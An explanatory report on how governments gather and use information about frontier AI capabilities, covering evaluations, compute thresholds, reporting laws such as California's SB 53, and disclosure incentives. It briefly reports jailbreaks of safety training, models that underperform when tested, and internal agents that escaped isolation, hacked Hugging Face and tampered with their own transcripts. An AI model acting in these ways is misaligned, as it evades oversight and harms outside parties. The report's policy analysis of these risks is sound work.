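# How governments gather and use information about frontier AI capabilities

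## What governments need to know about frontier AI, and who knows it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write software, answer questions in science and medicine, and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A small number of companies build them, most in the United States and China, and almost no one else can afford to. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, growing about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A university that doubts a company's claims about its model therefore cannot check them by training a comparable one.

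A minister may need to decide whether to restrict a frontier AI model, let civil servants use it, or warn hospitals and power companies that a new kind of attack has become easy. These decisions depend on what the model can do, how much that adds to what people could do without it, whether the developer's controls keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them, and how soon other companies will have an equally capable model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) observes that the people trying to govern AI often lack the information to tell whether they need to intervene, or which intervention would work.

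### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability at the time, and its *developer* is the company that trains it. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model on its release in March 2023 but is not one now. Some rules classify a model as frontier if its training used more than a fixed amount of computing power. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold. This makes sense because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers can now improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer while it answers, and a measure of training compute misses that.

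A *capability* is something a model can do when a competent person tries to get it to, whether or not it does it in normal use. A model that refuses every ordinary request to break into a computer network, but breaks in when a skilled tester asks in the right way, has the capability. A *capability evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do. For example, a tester might use a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to get past a system's defences and find a hidden piece of text. These exercises are borrowed from the training of human security specialists.

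*Elicitation* is the effort, tools and prompting that a tester uses to bring out a model's full ability. A model may fail an exercise when given one plain prompt but pass it when given a network scanner, room to take notes and twenty attempts. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the tester did too little to bring out its ability, and an official who sees only the score cannot tell which.

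A *safeguard* is a measure that stops users from reaching a model's harmful capabilities. For example, a developer may train the model to refuse requests for malicious code, or add a filter that blocks the answers. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting past safeguards. Some are very simple. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of behaviours.

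These terms matter when a company calls a model safe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a sample robustness claim from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for risky models. The claim is that malicious users cannot cause severe harm because they "cannot elicit the necessary capability", for instance because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks. A developer who argues this way concedes that the model may well have the capability, and bases the case for safety on a safeguard that one new jailbreak could undo.

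*Capability gain* is what a model, or a jailbreak of it, adds to what people can already do with existing tools. A jailbreak that makes a model recite a page of a published chemistry textbook adds almost nothing, but one that lets a novice find out why an experiment keeps failing may add a lot. Bengio and colleagues use a related term, marginal risk, for the increase in risk beyond what existing models and technologies already pose. Capability gain covers only ability, and the resulting risk also depends on who acquires that ability and what defences they face.

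### Measuring from the outside

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) set out an early and detailed plan for gathering this information. Jess Whittlestone worked at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic, an AI developer. They argued that governments learned about AI mainly by convening experts occasionally, which was too slow and haphazard. Finance ministries, by contrast, have regular inflation figures to help them manage the economy. They proposed that governments build their own permanent capacity to measure AI, by collecting information that reduces their uncertainty, and to monitor it, by repeating the measurements to detect changes.

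Much of the information governments needed was public. Researchers posted their papers online, published scores on shared benchmarks such as ImageNet, a test of image recognition, and often gave enough detail for a reader to estimate how much computing power a result had required. A government team could collect all this and see which abilities were improving fastest. It could also test products on the market, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did in 2019, when it evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many performed unevenly across demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted government to do the core of the work itself, with universities and firms as contractors, so that officials would set the questions and the state would gain people who understood the technology. They predicted that without this capacity, new products would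 surprise policymakers, who would then pass hurried laws, and companies would pay for measurement schemes that served their own interests.

A footnote set a limit. Governments would study what was commercially available, and would not seek privileged access to company information beyond what an ordinary customer could expect. (Elsewhere in the paper the two did allow that industry might share confidential information about emerging security threats.)

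Governments can no longer learn what they need to know about frontier AI just by buying and testing products. Leading companies now have internal models more capable than the ones they offer the public, as Bengio and colleagues report, so a government that waits for a product to go on sale learns about its capabilities late. Developers also know which safety problems arose in training and how a model did in internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Customers normally use a model with its safeguards on, which is the wrong condition for measuring capability. Some developments may never become a product that anyone could buy and test. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of proposals for US law, describes early signs that AI is speeding up AI development itself, and concedes that policymakers can see little of how far this has gone. Open-weight models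 are a partial exception, because anyone can download the finished model and examine it directly.

### Who holds what

Several public bodies now do some version of the work Whittlestone and Clark proposed, or collect reports that feed into it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier models, often before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, evaluates models before release by agreement with their developers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and receives reports of serious incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents under a state law.

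Most of the information these bodies need originates outside them. The table gives the usual position of each information holder, but the details vary with contracts and laws.

| Holder | What it sees first | What it cannot see | What it gains or loses by telling a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Unreleased models, internal test results, training plans, misuse on their own services | Classified threats; rivals' unreleased models; most uses of open-weight copies | Gain trust, expert help with testing and a voice in the rules; risk delay, restrictions, lawsuits and leaked trade secrets |
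| Government testers | Classified threats; their own results across several developers' models | Models, data and plans that developers do not share | Reporting is their job, but an unwelcome finding may cost them access where access is voluntary |
| Independent evaluators | Weaknesses that a developer's own tests missed | Classified threats; whatever the access agreement leaves out | Gain reputation and public contracts; may lose the developer's cooperation or fees |
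| Cloud hosts and large customers | Hosts: the size and timing of big computing jobs. Customers: failures in daily work | Hosts: what a job will produce. Customers: the next model | Gain official goodwill and perhaps a fix; risk breach of contract and the trust of a client or supplier |
| Security researchers | New jailbreaks and software flaws | The developer's usage records; whether others have found the same flaw | Gain credit and a repair, sometimes a bounty; risk legal threats, a closed account, or a leak that helps attackers |
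| Developers' staff | Skipped tests, internal disputes, worries that managers have not passed on | Other teams' work; the wider threat picture | Gain a hearing and, in some places, legal protection; risk job, shares and career |
| Forecasters | Trends across many models, and likely dates for new abilities | Private results; what one particular unreleased model can do | Gain influence and a track record; lose standing when they are publicly wrong |

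It follows from the top two rows that neither developers nor governments can estimate capability gain alone. The estimate requires comparing what a model can do with what hostile groups can already do. Developers hold most of the evidence on the model, but OpenAI accepts that the US government has classified intelligence, and expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, that no company can replicate. For example, a developer's biologists may establish that a model gives good advice on some laboratory step, but judging whether that matters could depend on an intelligence report that a certain group mastered the step years ago and is stuck on a later one.

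Cloud companies can tell governments early on that a client is running a very large computing job, but not much about what the job will produce. Very large training runs need very large data centres, which is why Whittlestone and Clark suggested watching where computing power goes. But Reuel and colleagues list classifying computing jobs, and verifying what a job really is, among the field's open technical problems.

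Bengio and colleagues note that external red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, have limited access but can find things that company teams do not. Forecasters are further removed from individual systems. The same report's scenarios for 2030 range from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration, which may help a finance ministry plan but is no use to an official who has to judge one model this month.

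The factors in the last column affect what others tell a government without being asked. If a cloud host reports nothing, the government can't tell from the outside whether the host saw nothing or is protecting a client.

### What "best available" means

Officials who cannot have complete information usually promise to act on the best available. In risk management, "best available information" is a principle of ISO 31000, a general guideline from the international standards body ISO (2018), but it is not one of the guideline's eight defined terms. According to *Ebook Risk Management*, a Malaysian polytechnic textbook, the principle means that people managing risk should draw on past and current information and on expectations about the future, and should explicitly account for the limits and uncertainties of both. The information should also be "timely, clear and available to relevant stakeholders".

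That rule requires only the best information there is, even if it isn't good enough. British civil servants work under a somewhat fuller rule. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government's guidance for its own departments, makes it a main principle that risk management be "informed by the best available information and expertise", and a department that doesn't follow the principle has to explain why in the statement that goes with its annual accounts. Under separate advice in the same guidance, the accounting officer (in a ministry, its permanent head) should also check that the information coming in is sufficient for effective decisions, which even the best available information may not be.

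For decisions about frontier AI, best-available information means the most reliable information a decision-maker can obtain before the decision has to be made. It includes what an official already has and what they could get in time by asking, testing or using legal powers. A test that takes six weeks could inform a decision due in several months, but not one due on Friday.

The phrase also hides three different problems, which call for different remedies.

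Sometimes even the best available information is poor. In 2025 several developers tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons, though probably nobody had better evidence than those developers. They released the models with extra safeguards. Clear results can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe models that became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, after researchers trained them to sound warm. The models' benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use, or do worse in tests than elsewhere. Consulting more people helps little if they all rely on the same weak tests. Until better tests exist, decision-makers face the evidence dilemma,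 the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting while harm may occur.

Other information is accurate but may be incomplete because it comes from an interested party, a source that gains or loses depending on what the government believes. Selective reporting is probably a bigger worry than outright lying. A developer can report ten true results and leave out the eleventh. It may have legitimate reasons to withhold information, since training details are useful to rivals and thieves, but Bengio and colleagues add that withholding it can also conceal bad practice, such as training on unlicensed material.

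OpenAI's proposals combine a factual observation with recommendations in which the company has an interest. The company is well placed to know that officials see little of AI-accelerated AI development, and it has no obvious reason to invent this. It also recommends that CAISI evaluate models without any power to block their release, and that federal law override state laws on the same risks. An official can accept the observation and treat the recommendations as the position of a company that would be subject to them. Verification helps officials use claims from interested sources. Reuel and colleagues define it as the ability of developers or third parties to check claims about how a system was made, what it does and how safe it is. A third party's check adds little if it relies on the developer's own data.

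Good information may also never reach the person who decides. A manager may not pass on an engineer's worry, a test result may sit in a classified report that the minister's adviser isn't cleared to read, or an incident report may go to an office in California while the decision is due in Washington. Whittlestone and Clark saw this as the likely way for their own proposal to fail, with a government paying for a measurement body that never quite connects to the officials who make policy. They advised starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a clear policy need and to identified people in government who want the answer. *The Orange Book Management of Risk* addresses urgent cases with agreed triggers for taking a significant issue to a department's board faster than routine reporting would. Neither step produces new information about a model, and a department can take both before it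 has tested one.

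## Choosing the questions and the models to watch

Information about AI is more useful to a government that starts from the decisions it may have to make and asks which findings would change them. For example, it could ask whether a model, with its safeguards on, can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, because a yes is a reason to delay the release. "How dangerous is this model?" is a poor question because almost any answer leaves an official unsure what to do.

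| Decision | Finding that would change it | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Warn defenders | The model finds and exploits flaws in software that hospitals or power companies run, faster or more cheaply than existing tools | Government testers; the developer; security researchers who have found a jailbreak that unlocks the ability |
| Delay a release | The model gives novices a large capability gain towards a biological weapon, and testers get past its safeguards within days | The developer, from its own tests; a government tester with early access and classified threat information |
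| Limit access to approved users | An ability helps defenders and attackers alike, and safeguards cannot tell the two apart | The developer, from its misuse records; cyber defence agencies; independent evaluators |
| Fund defences | Other developers, or an open-weight model, will have the same ability within a year or so | Forecasters; government testers who have compared several developers' models |
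| Legislate | The same problem recurs at several developers, and voluntary promises have not stopped it | Developers, through incident reports; independent evaluators; developers' staff |

A finding can matter a lot for one decision and hardly at all for another. For example, strong safeguards on a model are a reason to allow its release, but they have little bearing on whether to fund defences, because an open-weight model with the same ability may be released next year, and its users can remove any safeguards it has.

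It helps if officials set the list of possible decisions in advance. US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (the 2026 order) set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to models before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposed that every such review end in one of five outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a time-limited delay while more evidence comes in, or restriction under a named legal power. Testers who have that list can work out what evidence would move a model from one outcome to another.

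The answer then has to reach an agency that can act on it. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, suggested that CAISI produce evaluations for the rest of the government. Findings on biology would go to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, those on cyber attacks to the National Security Agency and the civilian cyber agency CISA, and those on financial risk to the Treasury.

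### What a test is worth

Arithmetic shows why the decision should come first. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 1,000 (in any unit), releasing a safe one causes no loss, and restricting any model causes a loss of 60, because people lose the use of it. Without a test, releasing the model has an expected loss of 100 (10% of 1,000), compared with 60 for restricting it, so a government that wants the smaller loss restricts it.

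The government could also use a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test flags 80 of the dangerous ones and 90 of the safe ones, 170 in all. It passes the other 830, of which 20 are dangerous. If the government restricts the flagged models and releases the rest, it loses 170 × 60 = 10,200 on restrictions and 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 on the dangerous models it releases. The average loss is about 30 per model instead of 60, so the test is worth about 30 per model. A perfect test would cut the average loss to 6, so no information about this model could be worth more than 54.

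The test is worth 30 only because the government acts differently on a pass and a flag. Restricting has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of danger is above 6% (60 divided by 1,000). The test therefore has value only if one result puts the chance above 6% and the other puts it below.

| Chance of danger before the test | Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance after a flag | Chance after a pass | What the government does | Value of the test |
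|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 47% | 2.4% | Restricts if flagged, releases if passed | About 30 |
| 30% | 80% | 77% | 8.7% | Restricts either way | 0 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 3.9% | 0.1% | Releases either way | 0 |
| 10% | 40% | 31% | 6.9% | Restricts either way | 0 |

The test is as accurate in the second and third rows as in the first, but the officials were already too worried or too relaxed for the result to change their decision. With these costs, the test is useful only if the starting chance is between about 0.8% and 22%. In the last row, poor elicitation causes the test to miss most dangerous models, so a pass isn't reassuring enough to change the decision.

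Real officials will not have such tidy numbers, and the 10% would be a judgement. But even without numbers, they can ask whether any result would change what they do. The answer is no if a minister has already promised to restrict the model, if nobody has the power to restrict it, or if the result will arrive after the release. The answer may also differ between decisions. Hospitals could still use a result that comes too late to delay a release to work out what to patch. If testing would delay a useful model by a month, at a cost of more than 30, the government in the example should skip the test.

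### Compute or capability

Governments can't test every model, so they need an easy way to choose which ones to examine closely. The usual method is a threshold for training compute, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵.

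Compute is convenient because, as De Mooy notes, a developer can measure it, knows it before training and needs expensive hardware to get it. For example, 30,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second would pass 10²⁵ operations in under ten days and 10²⁶ in about 96 days. A developer planning a three-month run can therefore tell beforehand which rules will apply.

Compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and it gets rougher every year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would therefore take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slowest rate, or in about seven months at the fastest. Lawmakers can keep lowering the compute threshold, but each cut brings in more companies and more harmless models.

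A compute threshold can also miss changes made after a model's initial training. Developers can fine-tune the model on new examples or train it further by reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Either method can change what the model can do without adding much to the compute total. Barnett also expects problems from distributed training, which spreads one large run over many small clusters. The compute total stays the same, but a regulator who watches only big data centres may never learn of the run.

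Thresholds also apply to one model at a time, but De Mooy argues that the capabilities that matter increasingly come from systems of agents that share memory, use tools and combine their work. A company could build a strong hacking system from fifty copies of a model below the threshold, and neither the compute figure nor a test of a single copy would show what the whole system can do.

The alternative is to choose models by measured capability, for example any model that can break into a standard test network unaided. This is much closer to what officials want to know, and it catches a model that was cheap to train but turns out to be dangerous. But somebody has to test the model first, so the developer can't be sure before training whether the rule will apply. A developer whose model is near the threshold also has a reason not to try very hard to elicit its full capabilities. The 2026 order's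 capability threshold is classified, which makes it even harder for developers to plan.

Most recent proposals combine the two. De Mooy would keep a public compute or capability figure as a first screen, then add capability tests and checks for major changes after training. The first screen would work like the key lengths that export rules long published to show which encryption products needed review. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for US law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It describes compute as an imperfect proxy and proposes that the regulator revise the figure regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability. This order seems right,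 because compute is good enough for deciding which developers to ask for information but a bad basis for deciding what to restrict.

### Models used only inside a company

Officials who apply either method only to released products will miss the unreleased models that companies use internally. In July 2026, some of these models did real damage outside the company running them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work on cyber evaluations, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require safety frameworks that cover internal models, but according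 to IFP, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

Attackers can also target internal models. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that AI systems doing research inside a company have an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took control of such a system could subtly influence the models it helps build.

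A government that watches only public models may also misjudge how fast the field is moving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, and METR thought AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The commentator thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still have argued that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at the same pace. Indeed, IFP reports that the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up in its own benchmarking as of August 2026.

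The 1.9 figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Even so, an official with only the public results would not have known there was anything to debate.

### Should developers have to report how far AI automates their research?

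Faster AI research would shorten the time available for every decision in the first table. Whether research keeps accelerating depends partly on what economists call the returns to research effort. If this figure is above 1 once AI does all the research, the growing AI workforce more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress fades. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from limited historical data. A better estimate would require data that only the companies have on how they split their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

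Some AI companies publish a little. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own count, which found that AI did 1% of the company's research and development without close human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost fully on such "patchy, voluntary releases" and that existing transparency laws do not focus on these indicators.

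ARI proposes compulsory reporting. Each covered developer would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI adapted this system from the reports that US listed companies file with the securities regulator. The reports would be based on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work and the share of AI output that a human examines. Developers would also report whether their reviewers can still do the job, for instance whether AI work arrives slowly enough for anyone to assess it. They would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not for a truthful disclosure alone.

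IFP wants much of the same information and more, including the gap in ability between internal and released models. But it wants companies to publish these figures voluntarily, and explicitly does not recommend a legal mandate. It would limit legal requirements to risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how a model should behave. Outside researchers could check and use the published figures, unlike those in ARI's mostly confidential filings. But a company with an alarming figure could choose not to publish it.

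ARI argues for a mandate mainly because human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so the best time to start collecting data is before the figures look alarming. A mandate has some support inside the industry. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, say governments should consider requiring standardised reports. One of them, Jack Clark, had proposed with Whittlestone in 2021 that governments study only what was commercially available.

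The first objection is that the metrics can mislead. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa estimates, using models, that a researcher's output has more than doubled, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Staff estimates are even less reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews for the later study, staff using the best internal model put themselves at about 12 times their unaided productivity,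 though the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The auditable figures ARI prefers would answer part of this objection, but a developer would still have some room to decide what counts as autonomous work.

The other objection is secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep out details that could speed up other developers. A government office holding such details from every leading company would be an obvious target for spies. IFP considers the commercial concern manageable, because leading companies probably know the industry-wide figures already and the public interest in the rest is very high. IFP would still hold back some details of new breakthroughs. ARI would put the filings under strict security controls and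 exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. Anthropic's stated worry is a much stronger reason to keep details from competitors than from a regulator.

Even accurate filings would be no use to officials if no figure in them would change a decision. IFP proposes that CAISI work out thresholds in advance. If one were crossed, officials would consider moving computing power and researchers from automated AI research to safety work, defences and wider use of existing models. Nobody has agreed on such thresholds yet. A White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is considering mandatory reporting, with recommendations due around the start of February 2027. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Clayton speaks mainly of incidents in which AI systems harm someone. If a rule covered only those, officials would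 learn of another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but not how much of the research behind the next model was done by AI.

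## Getting reports from developers

Until recently, developers mostly chose whether to tell governments about their models. The 2023 order created the first binding duty to report in the United States. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) summarises its terms. A company training a model above the compute threshold had to tell the federal government about the training, who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of its red-team tests. A lower threshold of 10²³ operations applied to models trained mainly on genetic sequences. The duty ended when the order was revoked. States then passed their own laws, which a governor can't revoke alone.

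### Following a report in California

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It puts heavier duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Suppose an engineer at one of these companies finds on March 1 that an internal model has been deceiving its overseers to get around a safety control. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), this kind of deception is a "critical safety incident", as is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, or a loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury. The company has 15 days from discovery, until March 16, to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if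 the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, says the law doesn't define "discover". The 15 days might start when the engineer reads the logs, or two weeks later when the lawyers agree on what the logs show.

A journalist can't obtain the report through a public records request. The office shares reports with state legislators and the governor, and may redact them first (CalMatters, 2025). If the company fails to report, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

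Large developers must also publish a safety framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. When they release a model, they must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Officials could learn from these summaries about models that are not available outside the company.

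The law lets developers decide much of what they disclose. A California Assembly analysis of the bill noted that it set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

The threshold for reporting an incident is also high. Apart from deception, an incident generally has to involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) lists the law's criteria for a catastrophe as 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. A model that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone, as happened at Hugging Face, may not meet any of these criteria.

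### Other states and the EU

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. Like SB 53, they require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. *Regulating the Frontier*, the American Enterprise Institute think tank's comparison of the three laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Illinois was the first state to require outside safety auditors.

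The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for these reports, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health.

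*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes two other features of the Code. The Code has signatories consider near misses, which the Act never mentions, when they reassess their risks. It also states that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which gives a company less reason to keep quiet when it is unsure whether it has to report.

| Rule | Who reports | What and when | To whom | Status and maximum fine |
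|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Developers training above 10²⁶ operations | Training activities, control of the weights, red-team results | US federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Critical incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk; summaries of internal risk every quarter | California Office of Emergency Services | In force; $1 million per violation |
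| RAISE Act | Large developers, above $500 million in revenue | Critical incidents in 72 hours; published framework | New York State | From January 2027; $1 million for a first violation |
| SB 315 | Large developers | Incident reports; published framework; outside audits | Illinois | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents without undue delay; answers to the Commission's questions | EU AI Office | Enforceable since August 2026; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

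The EU's maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. The European Commission can also ask for information without waiting for an incident. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that the Commission had sent formal requests to more than 30 AI providers by September 1, 2026, a month after its enforcement powers began.

### What California has received

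The public doesn't yet know how many reports SB 53 has produced. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page where developers and members of the public can file them, describes two kinds of confidential filing but gives no count of either. The office will begin publishing annual figures in 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). These will be anonymous totals, so readers won't be able to tell whether the incidents came from one developer or several.

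The totals will also be hard to interpret, because a low figure could mean that there were few incidents or that companies reported few of them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether developers comply and has to rely on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, with Scott Singer as lead writer, looks at how to put SB 53 into practice. It presents the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because the law generates evidence that later policies can use. Developers have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier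 AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

Ziosi says California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort incoming information about incidents. The level of detail matters because SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments. A promise to "assess biological risks before release" is much harder to break than one that names the test, the pass mark and the manager who decides, so a cautious lawyer will prefer the vaguer version unless the state requires more detail.

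### What to report, and to whom

Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose that developers tell only governments about their training runs and how customers use their models, since rivals could profit from these details. Developers would share information about risks, harms and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. For example, a developer would tell only the government how much computing power its next model will use. If the model then showed signs of helping with weapons development, the developer would tell all three groups, because its rivals' models might do the same.

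Other developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to join. Kolt and colleagues also want reports of near misses, which public incident databases mostly leave out. They concede that their categories overlap. For instance, a new method of making a model follow instructions may be both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

Most of this information exists only once a model does. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, asks what companies could share earlier. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to assess risks before and during training, and to share with their home governments what they could not publish. Belfield lists eight items that a company could disclose before a frontier training run:

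- when training will start and end
- how much compute it will use
- what is in the training data, for example biological sequences
- how capable the company expects the model to be, and whether it will approach a risk threshold
- how the company will watch for surprises during training
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it, how large it is and what powers it
- how the company protects the cluster, the staff and the model from spies and thieves
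- who will test the model, with what support and for how long

Officials can also check these items against one another. Suppose a developer reports that it will train for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. That comes to about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the same report gives the expected compute as 5 × 10²⁵, about five-sixths of the cluster's work is unaccounted for. Officials can then ask the developer about the gap, which may have a good explanation, such as other projects sharing the chips.

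A single early report would soon go out of date. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, suggest a report with versions before training, during training, before release and after release. They would like at least one version to arrive a month before training starts and another a month before release. The report would include "a full accounting" of the evaluations run on the model and the results. This requirement is important because it leaves developers less room for selective reporting.

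### What silence tells an official

Suppose a hundred developers each have a new model. A standard test would give each model a danger score of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90, with twenty models at each score. Each developer can publish its model's score or stay silent, but can't fake the score. All of them want to look as safe as possible. Officials will delay any model they expect to score above 60.

If officials know that every developer has run the test, a developer can't hide a bad score by staying silent. If no one published, officials would assume that each developer had the average score of 50, so the developers with 10 and 30 publish to show that they are better than that. The remaining scores are 50, 70 and 90, which average 70. A developer with 50 now looks worse than it is, so it publishes too. That leaves 70 and 90, which average 80, so the developers with 70 publish. Only those with 90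 stay silent, and officials can infer their score.

Now suppose only half of the developers at each score have run the test, and officials can't tell which half. Those that tested and got 10, 30 or 50 still publish. But the twenty that tested and got 70 or 90 can stay silent, like the fifty that never tested. The average score for these seventy silent developers is (50 × 50 + 20 × 80) ÷ 70, or about 59. This is below 60, so officials delay none of them, including the ten that know they scored 90.

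| Developers that have tested | Who publishes | Score that silence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All, and officials know it | Everyone except those with 90 | 90 |
| Half, and officials can't tell which | Those with 10, 30 or 50 | 59 |
| One in ten, and officials can't tell which | Those with 10, 30 or 50 | 51 |

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately set out the first case in 1981, and Ronald Dye added uncertainty about what a firm knows in 1985. Frontier AI is usually closer to Dye's case, because officials often don't know which tests a developer has run on an unreleased model, and the developer can always say it hasn't run a particular test yet.

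The example suggests that a reporting law should name certain tests and require every developer to run them and report the results. A developer with unfavorable results then can't stay silent and pass as one that never ran the tests. The list needs regular updating, since tests become too easy and developers may train their models to pass them.

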